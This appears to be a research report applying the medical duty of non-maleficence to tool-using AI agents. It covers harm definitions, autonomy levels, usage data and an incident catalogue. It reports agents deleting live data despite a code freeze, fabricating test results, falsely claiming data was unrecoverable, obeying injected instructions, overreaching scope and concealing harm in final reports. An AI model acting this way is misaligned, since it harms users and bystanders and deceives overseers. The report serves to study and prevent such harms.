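# Non-maleficence for AI agents: identifying and preventing harms from systems that act without case-by-case human review

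## What the duty not to harm asks of an agent's makers and users

Non-maleficence is the duty not to cause harm or impose undue risk of it. The term comes from medical ethics. This report applies it to AI agents, which are language models that use tools over several steps to pursue a task. Agents delete files, send messages, spend money and change live systems, often without anyone reviewing each action first.

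Suppose a laboratory's shared server is nearly full, and an analyst tells an agent to free some disk space. The agent lists the largest folders, deletes one called "old_runs" that nobody has opened for eight months, and reports that it has freed the space. The folder held the only copy of a colleague's measurements. This kind of harm requires no attacker or malfunction. The agent did roughly what the analyst asked, and a colleague who had no part in the exchange lost the data.

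### Acting and advising

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude AI models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Each action, such as a single command, email or payment, is a tool call. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the cycle that sets agents apart from simpler software, in which the agent gathers context, takes an action, observes the outcome and repeats. On the laboratory's server, listing the folders was one tool call and deleting "old_runs" was another. The output of the first fed directly into the second, without anyone having to review it.

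A chatbot could have made the same mistake with less damage. It might have told the analyst that "old_runs" looked safe to delete, and the analyst might have asked around first. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, also notes that chatbots often cause harm when people act on their output, whereas agents can cause it directly. With an agent, a person can reject a bad suggestion before it is carried out only if somebody has built in a step for doing so.

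Many tool calls change nothing outside the agent. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, separates tools that read or analyse data from "action" tools, which modify something outside the agent, for example by sending an email rather than just drafting it. Stein collected 177,436 publicly available tools built for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software, and estimated that action tools grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The upward trend is still clear even though the estimate rests on download counts, which don't measure how often agents called the tools once installed.

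### The principle and its medical origin

The Hippocratic Oath contains a promise to abstain from harm, but the maxim "First, do no harm" seems to date only from the nineteenth century, despite having a Latin version. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress gave the idea its modern form in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), where non-maleficence is one of four principles, alongside beneficence, justice and respect for a patient's right to decide.

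Beneficence is the duty to do good, which includes preventing and removing harm that comes from elsewhere. Non-maleficence is the duty to refrain from causing it. The two come apart on the laboratory's server. An agent that freed no space would have failed to help the analyst, but it would have taken nothing from anyone. Beauchamp and Childress treat the duty not to harm as usually, though not always, the stricter of the two, and the case gives some idea why. The analyst can expect help only because somebody provided an agent for the purpose. The colleague can expect not to lose data no matter who is tidying the server, and the analyst's consent to the clean-up does not waive that claim. (Philosophers dispute what counts as harm at the edges, but this loss is nowhere near them.)

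The duty not to harm covers imposing risk as well as causing injury. A surgeon who operates with dirty instruments wrongs the patient even if no infection follows. Similarly, a laboratory that lets an agent delete unfamiliar folders on a server without backups fails in its duty even if the folders turn out to be junk. Some risk is unavoidable, so Beauchamp and Childress use a standard of due care, which requires taking the care that a reasonable and prudent person would take in the circumstances and having goals important enough to justify the risks. Falling short of this standard is negligence. People can be negligent knowingly, by running a risk they recognise as unreasonable, or carelessly, by failing to look for risks. For example, a manager might let the agent keep deleting folders after learning that the backups had stopped, or might never check whether they were running.

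Other considerations can outweigh the duty. Surgeons cut people open, and an agent that must never delete anything is useless for clearing a disk. The philosophers Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert objected early to this flexibility, arguing that the four principles come from rival moral theories and offer no systematic way to settle conflicts between them. Engineering has a similar problem, because a developer cannot work out from "do no harm" which commands should trigger a warning, or how many needless warnings are acceptable to save one folder. Someone has to decide this for each kind of action, and the principle is mainly useful for determining whose losses to count and what standard of care to meet.

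AI ethics adopted the principle of non-maleficence early. In 2019, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena reviewed 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines and found non-maleficence in 60 and beneficence in 41. Those guidelines came before language-model agents and mostly addressed systems that predict, classify or recommend.

### Who holds the duty

Three parties usually shape what an agent does. The developer builds the model or the software around it, the deployer puts the agent to work in a particular place and grants it access, and the user sets the task. On the laboratory's server, the developer decided whether a deletion would require confirmation, the laboratory gave the agent write access to everyone's folders and kept no backup, and the analyst gave a loose instruction without mentioning that other people stored work there. Any of them could have prevented the loss with little effort.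 Under a standard of due care, each is therefore partly responsible, and none is excused by the others' failures.

In practice the division leaves gaps. Businesses use HubSpot's Breeze to build their own agents, and Staufer and colleagues call the finished agent a joint product of the platform and its business customer. The platform cannot foresee every setting where customers will use the agent, and the customer cannot inspect the underlying model. Such platforms generally offer protective features as optional modules that the customer must switch on. The researchers found no documented guardrails for 9 of the 30 products in the index. They worked from public information, so some of those products may have undocumented protections, but a deployer who reads the same documentation cannot count on them.

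An agent holds no duty in the full sense, because it cannot compensate the colleague or answer to a court. Staufer and colleagues use words like "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computational processes, without attributing human-like intentions to the software. Similarly, saying that an agent "follows" a principle means that its behaviour conforms to the principle reliably enough for people to depend on it. For instance, it looks for a second copy before deleting a folder, or stops and asks when an instruction is ambiguous. Developers can train for this, and Anthropic reports that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions. People still have to judge whether the training is sufficient for a given job.

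### Describing autonomy by the user's role

The care a deployer owes depends partly on how much of the agent's work a person still watches. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its design lets it act without the user's involvement. It distinguishes five levels by the role left to the user, and illustrates each with the same agent, tools and request for a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States.

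| Level | User's role | How the report gets written | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and leads the work; the agent suggests searches, summarises and completes code | Direct everything; the agent acts only when invoked |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks | Edit the agent's work or take over any part of it |
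| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, asking the user about direction and sources | Comment, pause the agent or have it redo a step |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it meets an obstacle, such as a login screen, or an action that needs sign-off | Approve or reject, and supply credentials |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything | Read the activity log and press an emergency off switch |

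Since the model and tools stay the same from row to row, the developer chooses the level. A very capable agent can run at level 1, while an agent that can only use a calculator can run unattended all day with high autonomy, though it can affect very little. Other scales separate autonomy from capability less clearly. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces one that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel adapted from the grading of self-driving cars. It runs from AI as a tool to AI as a fully autonomous agent, according to how much of the task the AI performs. The paper also observes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on tests of capability. The Knight Institute scale is more useful for preventing harm because it shows where a person could still step in.

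An agent's level of autonomy does not show how much depends on the user stepping in. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes whether a person must approve an action, which is a matter of design, from whether anyone can undo it, which is a property of the action. Deleting the only copy of a folder is equally final at every level, but the chance of catching it changes. At level 1, the analyst picks the folder. At level 4, the analyst sees the deletion beforehand only if somebody has marked deletions for approval or the agent classes this one as consequential, and Feng and colleagues concede that reliably identifying consequential actions may be difficult. At level 5, the analyst reads about the deletion in the log afterwards.

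Existing products span all five levels of autonomy. Staufer and colleagues place chat assistants mostly at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at 4 to 5. Business agents are at 1 to 2 while a customer configures them and often at 3 to 5 afterwards, when an incoming email or a database change can trigger them with no person present. Even at level 5, an agent is supposed to have an off switch, but four of the 30 products ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them.

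### How much agents do without supervision

Anthropic published one of the few direct measurements in February 2026. Its researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers using Claude through its API. They had Claude label each call based on the customer's standing instructions and the conversation up to that point. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person appeared to be involved in 73%. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

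These averages are only mildly reassuring. In a sample of this size, 0.8% is about 8,000 irreversible actions, and the published totals do not show how many of those had a person involved. People also appeared to be involved less often in harder tasks, with involvement falling from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests this is because approving every step becomes impractical as steps multiply, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more autonomy.

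The labels should be read with caution. When the researchers checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved but sometimes reported involvement where there was none, so they treat the figures for human involvement as upper bounds. The labels can also err in the other direction, because a customer may review the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Irreversibility is even harder to judge from a transcript, since the command that deletes "old_runs" looks the same whether or not a backup exists. The sample covers one company's models, and software engineering makes up nearly half of it. The researchers saw each call in isolation, so they could not tell when a series of harmless-looking steps led to a harmful result. Some of the most alarming calls were probably safety tests rather than real work.

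Anthropic has data on whole sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent. Half of all turns (the stretches between the agent's starting and stopping) lasted under about 45 seconds. The 99.9th-percentile turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users approved all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening, and argues against rules that would require approval of every action. This approach may well be right for code, which people can test before they release it, but it helps less with a deletion, which is over before anyone can interrupt.

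Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission prompts turned off entirely. Since 14 August, new sessions on the company's individual and team plans have by default sent each tool call to an automated check instead of to a person, although Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. The February figures for Claude Code therefore describe habits formed under a default that most of its subscribers no longer have.

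Businesses seem warier of letting agents change live systems without human review. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports a VentureBeat survey of organisations that use autonomous agents. In August, 56% of respondents already allowed some changes to live systems with only automated tests or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. Part of this 19-point drop in one month may reflect a change in who answered the survey.

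Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, looked for indirect evidence of autonomous AI in which days customers of the payments company Ramp use AI. Sunday's share of weekly use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card purchases. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. A reader of the post reasonably objected that customers' requests also arrive mainly on weekdays, so even an agent that answered them entirely alone would show little use on Sundays.

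None of these measures shows what the person involved contributes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) warns that where approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the policy states. Even experts can defer to an agent on decisions that are plainly theirs. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to carry out a realistic statistical analysis. On questions with more than one reasonable answer, the researchers had randomly assigned Claude Code an option to favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time.

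## Defining harm so that it can be checked

The principle "do no harm" gives a person or program reviewing an agent's actions little guidance on what to look for. *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) points out that the overwhelming majority of articles on algorithmic harm never define it.

In the case of the deleted "old_runs" folder, the analyst got what they wanted, so the deletion looks harmful only if the colleague is among the people whose losses count. Even then, much depends on what the colleague had a claim to keep, since losing irreplaceable measurements is more serious than losing a convenient shortcut. The loss also has to be compared with what would have happened otherwise. If the disk would have failed that night and destroyed the folder anyway, the deletion may have left the colleague no worse off. A reviewer therefore needs a list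 of affected people, a list of protected interests and a baseline for measuring losses.

### Setbacks and comparisons

In *Harm to Others* (1984), the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defined harm as a setback to a person's interests. He distinguished welfare interests, which almost everyone has, such as health, emotional stability and a minimal income, from ulterior interests, which are a person's larger goals, such as writing good novels or solving a scientific problem. The colleague's measurements mostly serve an ulterior interest. For the purposes of law, Feinberg counted a setback as harm only if it also wronged the person, so losing a fair race does not qualify. His account is a good guide to which interests to list, but deciding whether something has set one back still requires a comparison.

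Harm is usually judged by comparison with what would otherwise have happened. *Harm* (Hanna, 2015) states and defends the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event harms a person overall if that person would have been better off without it. This differs from comparing before and after. A failing disk can leave a project in worse shape on Friday than on Monday, even though an agent's work in between saved half of it.

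*A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (Klocksiem, 2012) lists and answers five serious objections to the account, two of which matter especially for AI agents.

One problem is pre-emption. Suppose the laboratory also runs a script that would have deleted "old_runs" at midnight, and the agent deletes it at noon. The colleague would have lost the measurements anyway, so on the comparative account the agent did no harm, which is hard to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives a starker case from Frances Howard-Snyder, in which an SS officer tortures someone to death while another stands ready to do it if the first does not. The second officer's readiness does not excuse the first. Likewise, if several agents on one server would all have made the same mistake, the comparative account implies that whichever one made it did no harm.

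The other objection is that this definition counts failing to benefit someone as harming them. In the standard example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin is worse off than he would otherwise have been, but Batman has not harmed him. Similarly, an agent clearing a disk could have reorganised the colleague's files so that they loaded faster. If leaving them alone is harm, then an agent harms everyone it could have helped, and there is no difference between the duty not to harm and the duty to do good.

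The philosopher Ben Bradley concluded from such cases that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that more coherent concepts should replace it. Researchers working with causal models have been more hopeful that harm can be defined.

### Measuring harm against a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the comparative account into a formula. They measure the harm of an action against a default action, which whoever does the measuring must specify. For outcomes that one can list, the formula is:

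$$h=\sum_{y^*}p(y^*)\,\max\big(0,\;U_{\bar a}(y^*)-U_a(y)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the harm, $a$ is the action the agent took, and $y$ is the outcome. The default action is $\bar a$, and $y^*$ is any outcome it could have led to. $U$ is the affected person's utility, which measures how good a result is for them, and its subscript shows which action produced the result. The term $p(y^*)$ is the probability that the default would have led to $y^*$, given what actually happened and the context in which the agent acted. Calculating this probability requires a structural causal model, a set of equations for how actions and background conditions produce outcomes. The $\max$ term counts only the cases in which the person would have done better under the default. Harm can be estimated before acting by averaging $h$ over the action's possible outcomes.

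Suppose the laboratory's server holds 100 projects and has a fault that will ruin half of them within a week if nobody intervenes. An agent can use either of two clean-up procedures. Procedure A moves projects to a healthy disk, but it works for only 60% of them and leaves the rest as they were. Procedure B rewrites every project in a new format. This gets round the fault but ruins any project that contains an old type of file. One project in five contains such files, and they are equally common among the projects that the fault would ruin and those it would spare. (The percentages are the ones Richens and colleagues use for two medical treatments.)

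| | Intact, of the 50 that would survive untouched | Intact, of the 50 that the fault would ruin | Total intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Procedure A | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Procedure B | 40 | 40 | 80 |

Both procedures leave 80% of projects intact, so comparing success rates cannot show which is better. Neither a larger sample nor a randomised trial would help, because each project goes through only one procedure and its record shows only what happened under that procedure. The procedures differ in which projects survive. The fault would have ruined all 20 projects that procedure A fails to save, but 10 of the 20 that procedure B ruins would have been fine if left alone.

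To apply the formula, let $U$ be 1 for an intact project and 0 for a ruined one, and let the default be to leave the server alone. A project that procedure B ruins would have had a 0.5 probability of surviving under the default, so $h=0.5\times(1-0)=0.5$. Procedure B ruins a fifth of all projects, so its expected harm is $0.2\times0.5=0.1$ per project. Procedure A's expected harm is zero. Reversing the subtraction gives the expected benefit, which is 0.3 for procedure A and 0.4 for procedure B. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, matching the rise in survival from 50% to 80%. Richens and colleagues prove that this relationship holds generally. An agent that maximises average outcomes will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in return for the same amount of extra benefit.

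The proposed remedy penalises harm separately by replacing $U$ with $V=U-\lambda h$, where $h$ is the harm and $\lambda$ is the agent's harm aversion. With $\lambda=1$, procedure A scores 0.8 and procedure B scores 0.7. Procedure B would have to leave about 87% of projects intact to match procedure A's score.

Such caution can greatly reduce harm with little loss of benefit. Using a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole fitted to clinical trials, Richens and colleagues found that a somewhat lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the drug's effect by only 2%. But the weight on harm, $\lambda$, has to be large enough. In another of their examples, an AI assistant managing an $80 investment with a low $\lambda$ still multiplies the stake twentyfold because the expected gain outweighs the expected harm. An ordinary risk-averse assistant, by contrast, never takes even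 a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, and may cancel the investment altogether, because it penalizes variability without distinguishing the market's swings from losses it causes itself.

The formula's drawback is that somebody has to supply the causal model. Richens and colleagues prove that no scoring rule based only on context, action and outcome can replace it in every setting. Under fairly mild assumptions, every such rule will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in the environment, even if the agent is retrained in the new conditions. For example, a developer could deduct extra points whenever a project fails under procedure B. If a software update then swapped the two procedures' faults, the same deduction would steer the agent towards the more harmful procedure. The theorem does not show that such a change is likely.

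A laboratory can often copy its server, run a procedure on one copy, leave another alone and compare the two project by project, which a doctor cannot do with a patient. This only works for effects that stay inside the copy, so it would not show, for example, how a customer reacts to an email.

### Entitlements and alternatives

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default utility $d$, a level of well-being below which harm becomes possible. In their definition, an action $x$ with outcome $o$ harms someone if $o$ is worse than the default, so that $u(o)<d$, where $u$ is the utility of an outcome, and if doing $x$ rather than some alternative $x'$ caused $o$ rather than a better outcome $o'$. They call the harm strict if, in addition, the outcome that would actually have followed from $x'$ is no worse than $o$.

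Their test for causation handles pre-emption by allowing one to imagine the alternative action while holding certain other facts as they actually were. The midnight script deleted nothing, because "old_runs" had already gone. If one holds that fact fixed and removes the agent's deletion, the folder survives, so the agent caused the loss. Richens and colleagues reach the same verdict by excluding the script's response from the comparison, but Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues offer no principled rule for what to exclude.

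Batman's decision about the golf clubs does not harm Robin, because Robin has no claim to them and the decision leaves him at the default utility. If Robin were Batman's long-serving caddy and had received a new set every season, the default would be higher and the decision would count as harm. Similarly, the colleague has no claim to faster files, but would have a claim to a nightly backup if the laboratory had promised it and assigned the agent to run it.

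The verdict also depends on which alternatives are considered. Beckers and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds, under rules that give its driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and injures Bob, though less badly than a collision would have. If its only other option was to do nothing, it harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can call the choice justified. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and he would have steered clear. If he is right, the injury counts as strict harm once that option is included. An agent tidying a server usually has time to ask someone first, so asking nearly always belongs among its alternatives.

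Each group has described cases that the other's definition handles badly. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes the recommended medicine to a patient who then has a rare and severe allergic reaction. If the default action is to follow the recommendation, the formula compares the prescription with itself and yields no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the comparison should be with giving no medicine, and they describe a thief who robs Bob, after which a friend gives Bob the same sum. Bob ends up with his original wealth, so if that is the default utility, the theft did not harm him. By the same reasoning, an agent that overcharged a customer would not have harmed them if support staff later refunded the money.

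It makes sense to record two baselines for an agent. Comparing the result with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing shows whether it caused a loss. Comparing the result with what the standing procedure would have produced shows whether the agent did worse than people were entitled to expect. If an agent faithfully follows a bad procedure and ruins a project, only the first comparison shows a loss, which suggests that the procedure is at fault. The deployer should set both baselines before the agent starts work, because after an incident everyone involved has a reason to prefer the baseline that clears them of blame.

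### Doing harm and allowing it

If the baseline is "leave things alone", an agent that does nothing can never cause harm. Philosophers have long disputed whether allowing harm is more acceptable than doing it. James Rachels asked readers to compare Smith, who drowns his young cousin in the bath, with Jones, who plans to do the same but finds the boy unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Rachels judged the two equally bad and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, agree. On this view, a patient has the same complaint whether an agent cancelled their appointment or declined to book it.

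Shelly Kagan pointed out that a difference could be irrelevant in one pair of cases and still matter in others. Frances Kamm offers a case in which she thinks the difference between killing and letting die matters. A bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people, but only onto a track where it will kill five others. If killing were no worse than letting die, the bystander could either divert it or do nothing. Kamm thinks the bystander clearly must not divert it. By the same reasoning, an agent should not delete one colleague's only copy of their data to make room for another's equally valuable data. The weight $\lambda$ quantifies this asymmetry. If doing nothing is the default, the two colleagues' gains and losses cancel out, but the deletion also incurs a penalty for harm unless $\lambda$ is zero.

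Warren Quinn argued that harming people is harder to justify than failing to help them, because their rights against being harmed are harder to override than their rights to be helped. In his view, an unjustified failure to help can still be just as bad as an unjustified injury.

There is also a practical reason for agents to give more weight to causing harm than to failing to prevent it. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. An agent that gave both halves equal weight would have grounds to interfere almost anywhere. It might shut down another user's program because it predicted, perhaps wrongly, that the program would fill the disk. The drawback of weighting them unequally is that developers can make an agent look safe by having it refuse too much, so they should also count the losses from refusals, even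 if they give those losses less weight.

Inaction sometimes amounts to doing harm. Philippa Foot's example is an actor who spoils a performance by failing to turn up. *Designing robots that do no harm* (Hutler, Rieder and colleagues, 2023) argues that a surgical robot that fails to remove a sponge from an incision causes the resulting infection, and does not merely allow it, because the robot had already taken on the task. An agent that deletes half of the original files while moving a project, then stops because an instruction looks doubtful, is in a similar position. If it had declined the job at the start and said so, the files would be intact and someone else could have moved them. An agent that silently stops making backups also causes harm if people are relying on them. Stopping is therefore safest before a task begins, and an agent that stops partway needs to leave things in a usable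 state and tell someone.

### How far an agent's responsibility extends

Even with that rule, an agent cannot be answerable for everything that goes wrong around it. Hutler and colleagues argue that designers must first define a machine's "sphere of responsibility", the set of harms that it has to avoid or prevent. They mean causal responsibility, not that anyone should blame a robot. In their example, a care robot that cannot climb stairs cannot be expected to prevent an accident on the floor above, but if it can perceive one, its sphere may include calling the emergency services. Similarly, an agent that can read a payroll system but not change it cannot correct a wrong payment, though its deployer may reasonably require it to report one.

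The boundary depends on the machine's task, abilities and surroundings, so a model's developer cannot set one boundary for all customers. Hutler and colleagues propose a useful test called the Partnership Principle. A person may hand a task to an autonomous robot only if they reasonably believe the robot will not violate the obligations they would have if they did the task themselves. They concede that the principle may not apply where little is at stake. For the laboratory, it means asking what a careful human administrator would have owed the colleague before deleting an unfamiliar folder.

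A task can also make some losses acceptable. A surgical robot has to treat the planned incision as part of the operation and a nicked artery as harm. When an analyst tells an agent to delete the analyst's own temporary files, deleting them is the purpose of the task, but the agent has permission to delete only those files.

### A harm list for agents

Turning these definitions into checks requires something more concrete than "interests". Hutler and colleagues propose a harm ontology, a structured catalogue that links features of objects to the vulnerabilities of the people nearby. In it, danger is a relation between an object and a person, so no object is dangerous in itself. This fits software well, because the danger of a command depends on what the command acts on and who relies on that target.

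*Machine Understanding of Harms* (Jebari and Greenberg, 2026) describes a way to fill in the catalogue, starting from verbs such as "puncture", "crush" and "poison", which convey both how an injury happens and that it is bad. Human analysts, with help from language models, work out which objects, properties, mechanisms and conditions each verb implies, and these become the features a machine should track. The method should carry over to verbs for digital harm. "Overwrite", for instance, implies an existing file, new content in the same place and no earlier version to return to, all of which a program can check. "Humiliate" would be much harder, because whether a message humiliates someone depends on who reads it and what they already think. The method produces a specification, and engineers still have to build a reliable detector for each feature.

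A shared list also makes incidents comparable. The CSET AI Harm Framework (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, combines a common core for identifying harms with parts that users can adapt. A deployer can likewise use the list below as a core and add to it, for example by including emotional harm for a companion product.

The entries should stay separate because adding up everyone's expected harm can give inappropriate answers, as Beckers and colleagues show in *Quantifying Harm* (2023). Taking one minute from each of a thousand people produces the same total as taking a thousand minutes, about two working days, from one person, but most people would regard the second as worse.

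People who never agreed to the agent's use have their own column because they can suffer any of these losses and are the easiest to overlook. They cannot change the agent's settings or stop it, and often do not know it exists.

| Protected interest | Losses to check for | Usual baseline | Third parties who never agreed to the agent's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Deleting, overwriting or corrupting the only good copy | The data as they would be if the agent had left them alone | A colleague who keeps files on the same server |
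| Money | Wrong payments, duplicate charges, runaway bills | The balance without the agent's transaction, ignoring later refunds | A customer whose card the agent charges |
| Privacy | Passing information to people its subject would not expect to have it | Who could see the information beforehand | People whose details appear in a user's inbox |
| Physical safety | Unsafe changes to equipment, medicines, alarms or vehicles | Normal operation, with every safety function working | Patients, passengers and passers-by |
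| Reputation | False or damaging statements, messages in someone else's name | What others would have believed without the message | The person whom the message describes |
| Other people's work | Breaking, undoing or blocking work, or creating work for others | The work as it would have gone without the agent | Volunteers who must sort through an agent's submissions |

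## Learning from incidents how harm comes about

A deployer who knows what people can lose still needs to know which features of a system might cause the loss. Past incidents are the best guide, but they need interpreting, because most reports describe the agent's actions at length and only briefly mention the conditions that made those actions harmful.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) recounts his posts about it. He had a prototype within hours, and by 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. On 18 July he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with invented data and false test reports.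 He then found that the agent had deleted the live database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles.

A code freeze was in force, so the agent was not allowed to change anything without permission. SaaStr reports eleven warnings in capital letters, although The Register appears to link those warnings to a different fault, a database of 4,000 fictional people. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it produced a confession that it had run unauthorised commands and "panicked" at empty query results. The confession is weak evidence, since a language model can generate a plausible explanation that has little to do with what led to the action. According to SaaStr, the biggest problem was that the preview, development and live versions of the app all used one database, which nobody at SaaStr had realised. A routine development step that cleared a table could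 therefore wipe out customer data.

The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data because it had destroyed every version. A day later he tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked, so anyone relying only on the first day's posts would have recorded a permanent loss. The Stack noted that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollback as covering database changes, and SaaStr says the agent had no access to that documentation. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, knowing what he knew now, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

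Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and, as NDTV reported, promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. Within days the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones. According to Replit's documentation, the agent's sessions now connect to the development database. The separation protects live data even if the agent ignores instructions, but it doesn't enforce a freeze. On 20 July Lemkin wrote that the agent had violated another freeze seconds after he posted about the problem.

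*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) distinguishes system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors in such incidents. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, such as the missing documentation at Replit. Contextual factors come from the agent's task, tools and information, such as the shared database. Cognitive errors are observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, such as running destructive commands in response to an empty result. The shared database was also a hazard, a feature of the environment that turns an ordinary action into a harmful one. A deployer can look for hazards before anything goes wrong, but an agent's errors are much harder to find in advance.

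### Most harm in ordinary use had no attacker

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and checked each against the most detailed source they could find. They corrected details in 76 of them, usually a number, date or model name. Their project, ROGUE-AI, then focused on 199 verified incidents that they could reproduce without training a model and in which an action the agent chose caused the harm.

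Of these, 72 caused harm in ordinary use. The rest were 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, 28 incidents from developers' own evaluations and 10 attack campaigns described in threat reports. The demonstrations are a poor guide to how harm comes about in ordinary use, because 88 of the 89 involved an adversary, compared with only 10 of the 72 harmful incidents. In the other 62, the agent was doing its assigned task and missed an ordinary hazard. Data loss was the most common harm, occurring in 32 of the 72 incidents. Disclosure of data and escapes from a confined environment accounted for 10 each.

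The researchers gave each incident one root cause, the one closest to the agent's decision. The examples below illustrate the definitions. Some come from other collections, and the example for failure escalation is invented.

| Root cause | What went wrong | Example | Incidents, of 199 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | The agent obeyed instructions in content it read | Hidden text in an email leads an office assistant to send private data to an outsider | 82 |
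| Unchecked authority | The agent took a high-impact step that a human process would have limited or confirmed | Coding agents put internal screenshots in public code repositories, using employees' accounts | 27 |
| Goal overreach | The agent left its assigned scope to reach its goal | Agents in an OpenAI security evaluation joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face | 27 |
| Wrong target | The agent acted on the wrong system, file, person, amount or unit | A wallet agent sent $441,000 in cryptocurrency after confusing units; a coding agent removed the live systems of DataTalks.Club | 25 |
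| Untrusted component | A tool was malicious, or changed after someone approved it | A mail tool secretly copies every message to an extra recipient | 21 |
| Instruction disregard | The agent broke an explicit rule | An agent changes a live system during a code freeze | 8 |
| Fabrication | The agent stated something false and someone relied on it | A support agent for the code editor Cursor invented a one-device policy, and customers reported cancelling | 6 |
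| Failure escalation | The agent's attempt to recover from an error did the damage | An update fails halfway, so the agent deletes the table to start again | 2 |
| Manipulation | Someone talked the agent into it | Customers persuade an agent running a vending business to give away stock | 1 |

Untrusted instructions are the largest category in the table because researchers publish so many demonstrated attacks. Of the 72 incidents that caused harm in ordinary use, wrong target accounts for 23, unchecked authority for 21, goal overreach for 10 and instruction disregard for 7. Only two were prompt injections, in which instructions hidden in content redirect the agent. A deployer who set priorities from the whole catalogue would prepare mainly for attacks and might never check whether the agent can mistake one database for another.

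The order of the top two causes means little. When another model relabelled the 72 incidents without seeing the original labels, its labels matched the originals on whether there was an attacker in 66 cases, but on the root cause in only 55. Unchecked authority is also partly a leftover category, because the labellers applied it only when no other cause fitted.

### Rebuilding an incident without its hazard

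A report that blames a shared database makes a causal claim, and ROGUE-AI tests such claims by experiment. The researchers rebuild the incident offline with synthetic data, then make a matched control that keeps the same task but lacks the blamed hazard. For a model $M$, the effect of the hazard is

$$\tau_M=\Pr[h\mid \mathrm{do}(H)]-\Pr[h\mid \mathrm{do}(\neg H)]$$

where $h$ is the harm, $H$ is the presence of the hazard and $\neg H$ its absence. The $\mathrm{do}$ marks that the experimenter sets the condition instead of waiting to observe it. If a model does as much damage without the hazard as with it, $\tau_M$ is zero and the explanation fails for that model.

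In the Replit rebuild, the agent's instructions include a code freeze, and a user reports that the search for executives in a demo application is broken. A project file documents that previews, tests and the live site share a database. The tests start by recreating the table of executives, so an agent that runs them to check its repair erases 1,206 live records. In the control, the same tests use a temporary database.

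After each session, a program inspects the database to decide whether harm occurred. It ignores the agent's own account, which can be unreliable. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. Each rebuild also has to pass checks before the test. A deliberately reckless script must be able to cause the harm when the hazard is present but not in the control, and a model from a different company checks that normal work on the task would lead to the hazard.

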